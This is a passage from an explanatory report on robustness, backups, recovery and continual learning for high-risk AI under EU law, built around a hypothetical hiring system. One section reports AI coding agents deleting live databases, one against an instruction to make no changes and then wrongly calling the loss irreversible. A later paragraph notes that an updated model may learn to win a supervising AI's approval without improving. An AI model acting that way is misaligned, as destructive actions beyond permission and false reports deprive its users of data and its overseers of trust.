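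CVs, hiring records and stored rankings are personal data, but program code is not. A company could therefore restore every CV, as Article 32 of the GDPR requires, and still be unable to rank them. Article 32 also calls for resilient processing systems, which partly addresses this problem, but it does not specify what to back up.

#### The NIS 2 Directive

NIS 2 applies to "essential" and "important" entities, mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. Article 21 requires them to manage backups and prepare for disaster recovery. Member states have been slow to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. According to *What NIS2 Expects You to Prove About Recovery*, a blog post by the recovery software vendor Elastio, the Commission had sent formal opinions to 19 member states by May 2025 because they had not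 reported full transposition.

A Commission implementing regulation of October 2024, available on EUR-Lex, sets more exact rules that directly bind some digital businesses, including cloud services, data centres, managed service providers and online marketplaces. A covered business must keep complete and accurate backup copies, including configuration data, outside the system's own network and far enough away to survive a disaster at the main site. It must set recovery times and retention periods, check the copies for damage and back up its logs. It also needs at least partial backup for staff with the necessary authority and competence, so a recovery procedure that only one engineer understands would not be enough.

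The software company may have to follow these rules if it is large enough and offers its ranking system as a cloud service. The chain probably does not have to, because ordinary retail is not a listed sector.

#### DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) binds financial firms. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, gives banks, insurance companies and investment firms as examples. DORA does not cover the chain, but the software company might sell the same ranking system to a bank.

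Under Article 12, available on EUR-Lex, the bank would have to set a written policy on which data to copy and how often, based on how critical or confidential they are. Article 11 requires the bank to test its recovery plans at least yearly for the systems that support all its functions, which would include recruitment. Except at the smallest firms, these tests must simulate cyberattacks and a switch to the backup facilities. After an incident, the bank must check that the recovered data are intact. Some of these requirements apply to the software company through its contract with the bank, which under Article 30 must provide for the recovery and return of the bank's data if the company becomes insolvent.

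Under DORA, a firm that restores copies on its own systems must use systems "physically and logically segregated" from the source system. *DORA038*, an answer from the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, confirms that DORA does not define the source system, which could be the system in daily use or the one that stores the copies. Separation from both is safer, because the firm can then inspect the restored records before it reconnects anything.

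#### Voluntary standards in the UK and Europe

The UK government intended its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) to be the basis for an international standard. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, published the resulting standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which repeats the code's recovery provisions word for word.

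Developers and "system operators", who run an AI system within their own infrastructure, "shall" create, test and maintain a recovery plan. Operators "shall" also adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks aimed at AI, but ensuring that they can restore a known good state is only a recommendation ("should"). An operator could therefore follow every mandatory provision and still be unable to restore a known good state.

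Both documents are voluntary, so "shall" binds only organisations that choose to follow them. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write the standards to support the AI Act, so following ETSI's standard does not by itself bring a presumption of conformity.

#### China

China's standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. A catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), classifies it as a "recommended" national standard. The standard builds on a February 2024 technical document with instructions for providers to set up backup and recovery for data, models, frameworks and tools, chiefly to keep services running. A companion standard on training data calls for backups of the data and an emergency response mechanism, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence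 Pre-training Standard*.

The main standard affects some companies more than its "recommended" status suggests. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, shows that the standard is aimed mostly at services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people, and that it supports the procedure for registering them. The provider of a public chatbot therefore has a practical reason to comply, while a ranking tool that only recruiters use is unlikely to be a target. CSET questions how far China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

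### When an AI agent deletes the data

Two incidents show why the rules on separate copies and recovery tests matter. Both involved AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. The agent reported that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function and it restored the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

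In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, was using Anthropic's agent Claude Code to manage its servers on Amazon's cloud. The agent ran a command that deleted the whole installation, including a database with years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too. By Grigorev's account, Amazon's support staff found a copy he could not see and restored the database about a day later. He then turned on deletion protection and set up backups that the agent could not reach.

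Lemkin had a working backup but did not know it, and he would have found out if he had tested the rollback function earlier. Grigorev's backups failed because the same access rights covered both the data and the copies. The software company can avoid this by keeping one set of copies in a separate account that neither its agents nor its ordinary staff can open. It can also use storage that prevents anyone from changing or deleting a copy for a fixed period.

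### Recovery objectives and clean restore points

Engineers plan recovery around two limits. The *recovery point objective* is the greatest acceptable loss of data, measured as a length of time. The *recovery time objective* is the longest acceptable delay before the system works again. DORA requires financial firms to set both objectives for each function but does not define either term.

Suppose the software company copies its data at 2 a.m. every night, and a disk fails at 3 p.m. The company loses 13 hours of applications. Since it could have lost almost 24 hours' worth, it can promise a recovery point objective of 24 hours but not one of four hours. If its engineers need one hour to find the fault, three to restore the copy and two to test the result, it can promise a recovery time objective of six hours. Copying more often would reduce data loss but would not make recovery faster.

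Both objectives depend on the latest copy being sound. Poisoned training data may make that copy unsound, and ETSI warns that developers are likely to discover the poisoning only after training, if at all.

Suppose an insider started altering the hiring records 35 days ago, and the company keeps its nightly copies for 28 days. Every copy then contains altered records, and even the oldest has a week's worth. The company can still meet its 24-hour objective, but it has no unaltered copy to restore.

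The company may still be able to recover an unaffected version of the model. If it trained one version 42 days ago and another 14 days ago, the backup from 28 days ago still contains the earlier version, which was not trained on the altered records. The company can restore that version immediately, but the backup routine will delete the last copy in about two weeks. The company also still has no clean set of records for training the next version.

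To be sure of a clean copy, the company must keep copies for at least as long as a problem can go unnoticed, plus the interval between copies. If a problem can go unnoticed for 35 days, that means keeping nightly copies for 36 days or weekly ones for 42. Nobody knows in advance how long a problem will go unnoticed, so keeping some much older copies is sensible. The company could keep nightly copies for four weeks, weekly ones up to three months and monthly ones up to two years. That takes about 58 copies, compared with 730 for keeping every nightly copy for two years.

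### Retraining and machine unlearning

Without a clean copy, the company can try to clean the records it has. If a log shows that staff added or changed 600 of the 20,000 records in the past five weeks, the company can set all 600 aside and retrain on the other 19,400. It loses some good records, but it does not have to work out which ones the insider altered. This only works if the insider could not edit the log and the company knows roughly when the tampering began.

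Retraining produces a new model, which needs testing like any other and will change some honest applicants' positions. The computing may take only hours for a small model, but retraining a large language model from scratch can be too expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model, which they call machine unlearning.

Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, give a formal definition. Training involves chance, so they compare probabilities. Let B be any set of possible models, such as all those that favour one college. An unlearning method must satisfy

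P(unlearned model in B) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in B) + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. The retrained model is one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. If ε and δ are both zero, the two models have exactly the same probabilities, and this is *exact unlearning*. Anything else is *approximate*. For instance, if honest retraining has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model that favours the college, then ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 allow the unlearned model a chance of up to 2.1 per cent.

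The obvious way to unlearn a record exactly is to retrain the model without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes a method that takes less computation. The company divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their outputs. To forget a record, it retrains only the model trained on that record.

How much retraining this saves depends on how the altered records are distributed. If the company divides its records into twenty parts by source and all the altered records came from one source, it retrains only one of its twenty models. If forty altered records are scattered at random, they will affect about seventeen of the twenty parts on average, and the company will have to retrain the model for each affected part.

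Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. Marino and colleagues cite some successes against poisoning but conclude that current methods mostly fail. Developers struggle to find all the poisoned records, and some research suggests that removing only some of them can make the problem worse. Poisoned and clean records also overlap, so removing the influence of the poisoned ones can damage what the model learned from the clean ones. The sensible test is whether the harmful effect has gone, for example whether a CV containing the trigger phrase now gets the score it deserves.

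The software company should retrain if it can. Unlearning makes more sense for a company that cannot repeat the original training, but that company should not assume the procedure removed the poison just because it ran without errors.

### Old copies and the right to erasure

Keeping backups longer makes a company more likely to have a clean copy, but it also means holding more old personal data. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can in many situations demand that an organisation erase their data without undue delay. Suppose a rejected applicant does this in March and the company deletes her record from the live database. Her CV is still in the monthly backup from January, so restoring that backup in June would put it back in the live database.

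Deleting one person's data from every old backup is slow and may damage the backups, and it is impossible if the storage prevents any change. A practical option is for the company to keep a separate list of erased records, containing only a code for each, and delete those records whenever somebody restores a backup. The company can also encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy that key on request, as long as it does not keep the keys in the same backup.

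Neither method gives the company a right to keep copies forever. It needs a fixed retention period that it can justify. The time realistically needed to discover tampering is a better justification than cheap storage. The company can keep old weights for longer than old CVs, because weights usually reveal much less about individuals.

A model trained on personal data may still contain some of it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that such a model is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. If a model does contain personal data, keeping an old version of it raises the same problem as keeping an old CV. Marino and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether the right to erasure requires unlearning and whether unlearning could satisfy it.

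### Whether a second model helps

A copy of a model makes the same mistakes as the original, so the provider of a hiring system might add a different model and send an application to a recruiter whenever the two disagree. This is less useful the more often both models are wrong about the same application.

Suppose two models each wrongly accept or reject 5 per cent of applications. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of applications. But if the second model errs on 40 per cent of the applications that the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.40 = 2 per cent. With 3,000 applications, that is 60 undetected errors instead of seven or eight.

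The models with shared errors disagree on 6 per cent of applications, or 180, while the independent models disagree on 9.5 per cent, or 285. If the company only counts disagreements, it could easily mistake the smaller number for a sign of quality.

Language models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models on two public collections of test results and a CV-screening task. In one collection, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If two models picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would choose the same one a third of the time.

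This figure measures how often two wrong answers match, not how often both models are wrong, so it can't be compared with the 40 per cent above. It still shows that the errors are far from independent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More worryingly, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities grew.

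A second model from another supplier may not be a useful check, because it may repeat the first model's errors. The company should measure this overlap on its own job applications. If the first model makes 50 errors in a test of 1,000 applications and the second repeats 20 of them, the estimated overlap is 40 per cent, with a confidence interval from about 28 to 54 per cent. A less accurate second component may be more useful if it fails on different cases. For example, a simple rule that checks for a required driving licence cannot assess an applicant's work history, but unusual wording in her description of her last job will not make it miss the licence.

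### Stopping the system safely

Somebody has to choose the limits that trigger a fail-safe plan. Suppose about 1 per cent of CVs normally score zero, usually because the file is damaged. The company could stop the system whenever five or more of the latest 50 applications score zero.

In normal operation, the rule would be triggered by chance in about one in 7,000 batches of 50 applications. If a fifth of applicants use the affected format, about 21 per cent of applications score zero after the Sunday-night update. The rule would then stop the system within the first 50 applications about 99 times in 100, and the chain would lose part of Monday morning instead of four days. The rule would miss a fault that lowered one group's scores by five points, so the company also needs other limits, such as one on changes in the average score.

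AESIA recommends alerting the people responsible first, then shutting the system down automatically if they do not respond within a period established as safe. For a hiring tool that could be an hour, since no one is hired or rejected within minutes. The plan should also state when the system may restart. Springlex's *Article 26 ICT response and recovery plans* (2024) shows that DORA's detailed rules require this of financial firms, whose recovery plans must specify the conditions for activating and deactivating those plans.

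The stop function in Article 14 of the AI Act must bring the system to a halt in a safe state, but what counts as safe depends on the task. A surgical robot that loses power in the middle of a cut could injure the patient. A system that ranks job applicants can stop without hurting anyone, but it may leave a half-finished list that recruiters mistake for a complete one. A safe stop would hide that list, hold back automatic rejection letters and keep every application available to recruiters.

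### Carrying on without the model

After the system is stopped, the chain still has forty posts to fill. If the previous version of the system works, returning to it is usually best. Otherwise, the chain can fall back on fixed rules or on people.

#### Fixed rules

A program could check whether applicants have the right to work, can do the required shifts and hold any necessary licence. Such rules are predictable, and a recruiter can explain them to a rejected applicant. However, they do little to identify who would be good at the job, and a badly chosen rule can do as much harm as a bad model. For example, a rule that rejects anyone with a career gap would apply the old recruiters' prejudice more consistently than they did. If the provider builds a rule-based mode into its product, it should also test that mode and declare its accuracy separately, because the model's accuracy figure does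 not apply when the model is off.

#### People

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the Act's requirements into a list of checks. One is whether the system can hand control to a human after a failure. The paper classifies this as a check on controls, which confirms that the mechanism exists but does not test how well it works, so a company could pass it with a written procedure that no one could carry out.

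Capacity is the more obvious obstacle. At four minutes each, reading 3,000 applications takes 200 hours. Five recruiters who can each spare four hours a day would need ten working days. A chain that bought the system to employ fewer recruiters may have only two, who would need five weeks.

If there is no time to read everything, recruiters should read the applications in random order until they have enough good candidates. About one application in twenty is suitable, so they would have to read about 800 to find forty, which takes five recruiters less than three days. They would need to read more to allow for people who turn the job down. Many good applications would go unread, but every applicant would have the same chance, whereas reading in order of arrival favours people who heard about the job early.

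Lack of practice is harder to notice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines it at four Polish medical centres where doctors had begun to use an AI system that points out possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the system, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards.

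The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop. Judging CVs is also a different skill from the one the study measured. But these were experienced specialists, and the drop appeared within months. Recruiters who have read only the top of a ranked list for two years may have forgotten how to recognise a good application further down.

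The chain can guard against this at little expense. A few times a year, recruiters could handle one vacancy with the system switched off, working from the stored applications and timing themselves. Buscemi and colleagues also list controlled fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break part of a system under realistic conditions to test whether it can handle the failure. If the software company did this during the recruiters' exercise, both would learn whether the alarm goes off, whether the previous version can be restored and whether staff still know where the applications are stored.

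## Systems that keep learning after release

Returning to an earlier version is simple if the ranking system changes four times a year. If it learns from every hiring decision, it may change many times a day, and nobody will have tested most of those versions. Article 15(4) has a separate rule for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release, but it is not obvious which systems those are.

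### Which systems the rule covers

A model *learns online* if it adjusts its parameters continuously as new data arrive. If a system that ranks job applicants learned online, each hire or rejection would shift its rankings slightly, without anyone approving the change.

With *periodic retraining*, the software company collects new records for a month or a quarter, trains a new version and installs it. The model stays the same between releases.

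A *fixed model* never changes, but its outputs can change the environment it is used in. Once applicants hear that a screening system favours certain phrases, they will all use them, and the phrases will no longer help to identify good candidates.

Nolte and colleagues read the rule as applying specifically to online learning. Recital 128 of the AI Act supports this reading, because it describes systems that continue to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". AESIA also advises providers to take the same measures for systems that they retrain through updates. It presents this advice as an extension of its recommended measures, so it may not be claiming that the law requires providers to follow it.

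AESIA's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because a model that learns from each decision immediately and one that learns from the day's decisions overnight are exposed to the same errors. The narrower reading would let a provider avoid the rule just by delaying the learning. But the recital favours that reading, and a court could well adopt it.

Providers of the other two kinds of system must deal with feedback loops in either case. Nolte and colleagues point out that these loops can make even a fixed model less accurate, so the general duty in Article 15(1) covers them. A provider outside the special rule would avoid only the stricter duty to reduce the risk of feedback loops "as far as possible" and to address any that remain with "appropriate mitigation measures".

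### Why a feedback loop can go unnoticed

Suppose 1,000 applicants to the chain of shops meet the basic requirements. Half have a career gap, and 30 per cent of each half would do the job well. The training data include only fifty people with a career gap, and prejudiced managers gave five of them good ratings. Assume for simplicity that the model has no other information. It therefore predicts that 30 per cent of applicants without a gap will do well, but only 10 per cent of those with one.

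The chain fills its forty posts from the top of the list, so everyone it hires has an unbroken career. About twelve of the forty do well, as the model predicted. The company adds the forty results to the training data and retrains the model. The model's estimate for people without a gap becomes more precise, but its estimate for people with a gap stays at 10 per cent because there are no new results for them. After ten rounds, the company has 400 new results, all consistent with the model, so a test on the people the chain hired would reveal nothing wrong.

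The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights simulated a similar loop in policing for its 2022 report on bias in algorithms. Predictions determined where the police patrolled, and the crimes they recorded there became training data for later predictions. The simulation showed how patrols could become concentrated in some neighbourhoods even if crime there was not correspondingly higher.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. If they always patrol the district with more recorded crime, and only patrols record offences, the next 100 recorded offences will all come from the first district, bringing the totals to 160 and 40. Reports from victims would weaken this feedback loop if people in both districts report crime equally often. A simulation can show that a loop forms under certain assumptions, but not how common such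 loops are in real police forces.

AESIA's example of a system that detects false police reports contains a loop of this kind, although AESIA does not discuss it. Officers can enter the correct answer when the system makes an error, and the provider adds an anonymised copy to the data for a future update. But if the system wrongly labels a complaint false and the police drop it, they will rarely find out that it was true. Most corrections will therefore concern false complaints that the system labelled true, which is a less serious error.

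Engineers may also miss these loops because the research is divided. Nolte and colleagues note that most work on biased feedback appears in the fairness literature, which has traditionally been separate from the robustness literature. A company that gives Article 15 to its robustness team should make sure that someone on the team knows both literatures.

### Testing some of the rejected applicants

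To correct the error, the chain needs results for people the model rejects. It could invite a random 5 per cent of the 960 rejected applicants to a half-day work trial. That is 48 people, about 25 of whom will have a career gap.

Suppose eight of the 25 do well. The success rate is 32 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 17 to 52 per cent, so the model's estimate of 10 per cent is already doubtful. If 30 out of 100 have done well after four rounds, the interval narrows to between 22 and 40 per cent.

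The company must also give the new results enough weight. If it just adds the 25 records to the fifty old ones, the estimate rises only to 13 out of 75, or 17 per cent. But each person in the trial represents twenty rejected applicants and should count twenty times:

(5 + 8 × 20) / (50 + 25 × 20) = 165 / 550 = 30 per cent

Each trial would take €60 of a supervisor's time, so a round of 48 would cost about €2,900. The applicants also give up half a day, so the chain should pay them and consider hiring those who do well. The supervisors should not know which applicants have a career gap, because prejudiced judgements would put the old error back into the new data.

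Alternatively, the chain could fill four of its forty posts by drawing lots among the rejected applicants. It would then see how people perform in the actual job, which a half-day trial predicts only roughly. But only about two of the four would have a career gap, so collecting 25 results would take twelve rounds. If the two groups are equally able, the lottery would not lower the quality of the chain's hires. If the model had been right about career gaps, the chain would lose about one good employee every two or three rounds.

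In both schemes, the chain draws from all rejected applicants, not just those with a career gap. This makes the test less efficient for that group but can reveal errors about groups that nobody suspected.

In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Li, Raymond and Bergman tested a related idea on a large company's past job applications. Their algorithm gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain. The applicants it selected for interview were more diverse and more likely to be hired than those the company had chosen. A conventional algorithm also improved the hiring rate, but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The study measured quality by whether applicants were hired, so it does not show how well they would have done the job.

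### When repeated retraining settles down

Random testing supplies missing data, but it does not help when people change their behaviour in response to the model. Perdomo and colleagues set out a theory of this effect in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the data it is supposed to predict.

Suppose the ranking system learns how many phrases from the job advertisement a typical CV contains and treats that number as the norm. Applicants use ten such phrases by habit and, on average, add half a phrase for every phrase in the norm. The first norm is 10, so the next CVs contain an average of 15 phrases. Retraining raises the norm to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, until it settles at 20. But if applicants added 1.2 phrases for every phrase in the norm, the norm would rise from 10 to 22, 36 and 54, and keep rising.

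The general condition for repeated retraining to settle is

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, measures how much the data change when the model changes. The strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the model's error rises as its parameters move away from their best values. The smoothness constant, β, measures how strongly a change in the data or parameters affects the slope of the error curve. Each round of retraining makes a smaller correction than the last only if people react weakly enough to the model and the data identify one best model clearly enough. In the example, γ and β can both be set to 1, so the norm settles if applicants add less than one phrase for each phrase in the norm.

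Real systems may not meet this condition. Strong convexity requires a bowl-shaped error curve with a single lowest point, and neural networks generally have far more irregular curves. Perdomo and colleagues showed that without strong convexity, retraining may fail to settle no matter how weakly people react. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) established that γ/β is also a sharp threshold for gradient descent, the usual method of training in small steps. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the guarantee disappears if any of the assumptions fails. A particular system might still settle, but its provider could not rely on the theorem.

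The software company would also struggle to measure ε, because applicants may react weakly for a year and then very strongly in the week after a popular website publishes a list of winning phrases.

Researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) drops the requirement that the error be convex in the model's parameters, but defines sensitivity differently. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that retraining can settle without any assumption about how the data change in response to the model, if the company chooses at random among the versions it has trained. This result still requires strong convexity. An employer would also find it hard to explain to applicants why chance decided which version assessed them. The original kind of condition remains in use, for example in *Conformal Prediction at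 Performative Equilibrium* (November 2026).

A stable model can still be a poor one. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a stable model as one that remains optimal for the data that its own use produces. The model that underrates people with career gaps fits this description, because retraining on the chain's hires never changes its estimate for them. A provider therefore can't show that it has dealt with feedback loops by reporting only that its model has stopped changing.

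### Catastrophic forgetting

A model can also get worse because new training overwrites what it learned before. Suppose the company first trains its system to rank shop assistants, then updates it with applications for warehouse jobs and later for driving jobs. Each update changes weights that the earlier rankings depended on. The table shows how accurate the system might be after each stage.

| Latest training data | Shop assistants | Warehouse staff | Drivers |
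|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistants | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| Warehouse staff | 78% | 88% | 58% |
| Drivers | 72% | 83% | 86% |

AESIA recommends several measures for monitoring this, including backward and forward transfer. *Backward transfer* is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the time the model learned them and the end of training. Here it is ((72 − 90) + (83 − 88)) / 2 = −11.5 points, so the system has forgotten a good deal. *Forward transfer* measures how much earlier training helps with a task the model has not yet learned. If an untrained model would be right half the time, forward transfer here is ((55 − 50) + (58 − 50)) / 2 = 6.5 points. A company that tested only the latest task would find 86 per cent accuracy and miss that the figure it had declared for shop assistants was now 18 points too high.

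The simplest remedy is to retrain from scratch on all the old and new data, but that is expensive for a large model. AESIA lists several alternatives. *Experience replay* mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. This requires the company to keep old CVs, which may conflict with its duty to erase personal data. *Generative replay* uses artificial examples instead, but the model will also learn any mistakes in them. *Piggyback* leaves the original weights unchanged and learns which of them to use for each new task.

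Another method, *elastic weight consolidation*, makes it costly to change the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks:

total loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of weight i and θᵢ its new value. Fᵢ estimates how much the earlier task depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. With λ = 1, changing a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss if Fᵢ is 10, but only 0.0125 if Fᵢ is 0.1. Training will therefore mostly change the less important weights. If λ is too high, the model will hardly learn the new task. AESIA also recommends tracking the storage and computing that these methods require.

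### Changes planned in advance

Even an update that improves the system may require a new conformity assessment, because Article 43(4) requires providers to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes an exception for future changes that the provider defines during the first assessment and records in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. After such a change, the system must still satisfy Article 15.

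The exception and the rule on feedback loops both apply to systems that "continue to learn". A company that retrains its system every quarter but denies that the system continues to learn would therefore weaken its claim to the exception. The company could still rely on the definition in Article 3(23), under which a change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment.

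*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, reports in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that the AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed model, called the predetermined change control plan.

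The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts, which the August 2025 version keeps. The first describes a limited number of specific changes, how often they will happen, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every device will get the same ones. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application.

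Before release, the manufacturer tests the updated device on data kept away from its developers, against criteria set in advance. It compares the update with the latest version and also with the original device, because small losses add up. If each version could be two points worse than the last, five updates could lose ten points without failing a test. If an update fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, it must record the failure and not release the update. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may have to submit a new application, and the FDA can seek a court order or seize the product.

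*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under such a plan. The product, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from CT scans. The second version also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version when that information is missing. In a test of both versions on the same 300 patients, the first identified 41.0 per cent of those with the disease and the second identified 44.6 per cent. The first correctly cleared 86.6 per cent of those without it, and the second cleared 88.0 per cent.

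The plan required evidence that the new version was less than ten percentage points worse on either measure, and the new version passed easily. The improvement could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval for the first difference ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points. Ten points is a generous margin for a test that finds fewer than half of the cases. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer. The study reused the patients from the first version's main study, which makes the comparison fair, but a manufacturer that reuses one test set for many updates will gradually fit its product to that set. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

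Few manufacturers have used these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports a study that found them for only 43 (5.4 per cent) of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or one in six. The researchers Eglovitch cites could not identify why so few manufacturers used the plans. Only 72 per cent of the plans they examined reported all four elements they looked for, so the public may learn little even from an approved plan.

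### One update from proposal to withdrawal

The software company could use a similar procedure for its ranking system. Suppose its plan, written for the first conformity assessment, allows quarterly retraining on new records from existing customers, as long as the types of job and the information the system uses stay the same. Under this plan, recall may not fall more than two points below that of either the original or the latest version, overall or for any group the plan names.

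In March, the engineers propose an update that adds the results of the work trials. They write down which records they will use and what they expect to improve. Colleagues who did not train the model then test the update on applications from people who are not in the training data. Its recall is 91 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the original version and 92 per cent for the latest one, so it passes. No group falls below its limit.

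The company then releases the update to a small share of users, a method called a *canary release*. AESIA recommends this method, but hiring needs a variation on it because the same version should rank everyone who applies for the same post. Otherwise, an applicant may lose the job because of which version ranked her. The company therefore assigns whole vacancies to the new version at ten randomly chosen branches. The old version also ranks these applications, but the recruiters do not see its results.

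After four weeks, the ten branches have received 2,000 applications. Each version has shortlisted 200 people, and 180 people are on both lists. Recruiters read the other forty applications without knowing which version shortlisted them. They judge 15 of the 20 people shortlisted only by the old version to be suitable, but only four of the 20 shortlisted only by the new version. The new version therefore shortlisted eleven fewer suitable people, and recruiters had to read only forty applications to find this out. If the versions were equally good, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

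The plan sets the limit at five, so the company withdraws the update. It restores the previous version, reranks the applications for all open posts and asks the recruiters to reconsider the 15 people before filling any of those posts. It also tells the chain what happened and records the failure. The engineers discover that the ten branches had advertised many part-time posts, which were almost absent from the test set. They add such posts to the test set and start again.

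If the update had succeeded, the company would have released it to the other branches and kept monitoring it, because four weeks is too short to see how well new employees perform. If the system's accuracy had changed, the company would also have had to update the declared figure. AESIA expects providers to revise the documentation after each retraining. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will track harmful events for each update and whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. The software company's plan should also cover returning to an earlier version, so that nobody has to argue during an emergency about whether this counts as an unplanned change.

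### Whether a plan can cover open-ended learning

A plan works well for this kind of update because the company knows what will change and can test the result before anyone relies on it. Online learning leaves no time for such a test. One solution is to let a copy of the model learn in the background and release it only at intervals, after testing, which turns online learning into periodic retraining. A hiring system would lose very little, since the qualities of a good candidate do not change from hour to hour, but a system that must react to a new type of fraud within minutes might lose much of its value.

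The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them. If the only boundary is that each new version must pass a fixed set of tests, the plan may allow changes that the tests' designers didn't think of. In one FDA example, a manufacturer retrains software that detects when a patient's condition becomes unstable, and finds that it can now predict instability before it occurs. The manufacturer must submit a new application before marketing this ability, because its update plan contained no method for testing predictions.

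*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) treats the FDA's plan as the main regulatory route for medical systems that change themselves, from ordinary retraining to agents that go on improving without help. That role is too broad for the plan, because the FDA recommends that it cover specific changes that a manufacturer can verify, and nobody can list in advance the changes that an agent will invent. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* is closer to the FDA's text when it says that an authorised plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

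Automating the tests does not remove the difficulty, because if one AI system judges which updates to another are improvements, the second may learn to get the first's approval without getting better at its task. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each update chosen this way. It notes that the FDA, in its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, asks how to evaluate a supervising AI system but does not specify what evidence is needed for the updates that system chooses. Evaluating each update independently is sensible, but it limits how fast a system can change.

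Another approach is to limit a changing system's errors instead of its changes. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops guarantees against false positives, such as announcing a discovery that is not real, for a system that evaluates scientific studies while its method keeps changing and can pass difficult cases to a human expert. These guarantees would be hard to apply to hiring, where competent recruiters disagree about who is suitable and the employer never learns how most rejected applicants would have performed.

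The EU exception is also easier to abuse than the American one. The FDA examines a plan before the device goes on sale, while the provider of a hiring system normally carries out its own conformity assessment. The provider could write "the model will improve through use" and approve that as a plan. An authority could later object that this is not the detailed description Annex IV requires, but by then the system may have ranked applicants for years.

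## Reliability and reproducibility

When an authority or a rejected applicant questions an old ranking, someone has to find out what the system did. They can run it again, but it may produce a different ranking even if nobody has changed the model. If the ranking is the same, the system is reproducible in that respect, but it may still be unreliable, because the ranking can be wrong both times.

AESIA describes reliability as consistency between initially estimated values and later ones. By that description, a system can be reliable and still be wrong, for example if it wrongly rejects the same applicant every time.

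### Four meanings of "reproducible"

| What stays the same | In the ranking system | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The same CV gets the same score | Rejected applicant |
| Test result | A second run of the test gives the declared recall | Regulator |
| Model | Training again on the same records gives the same model | Provider |
| Conclusion | An outsider with new data also finds the rankings fair | Court |

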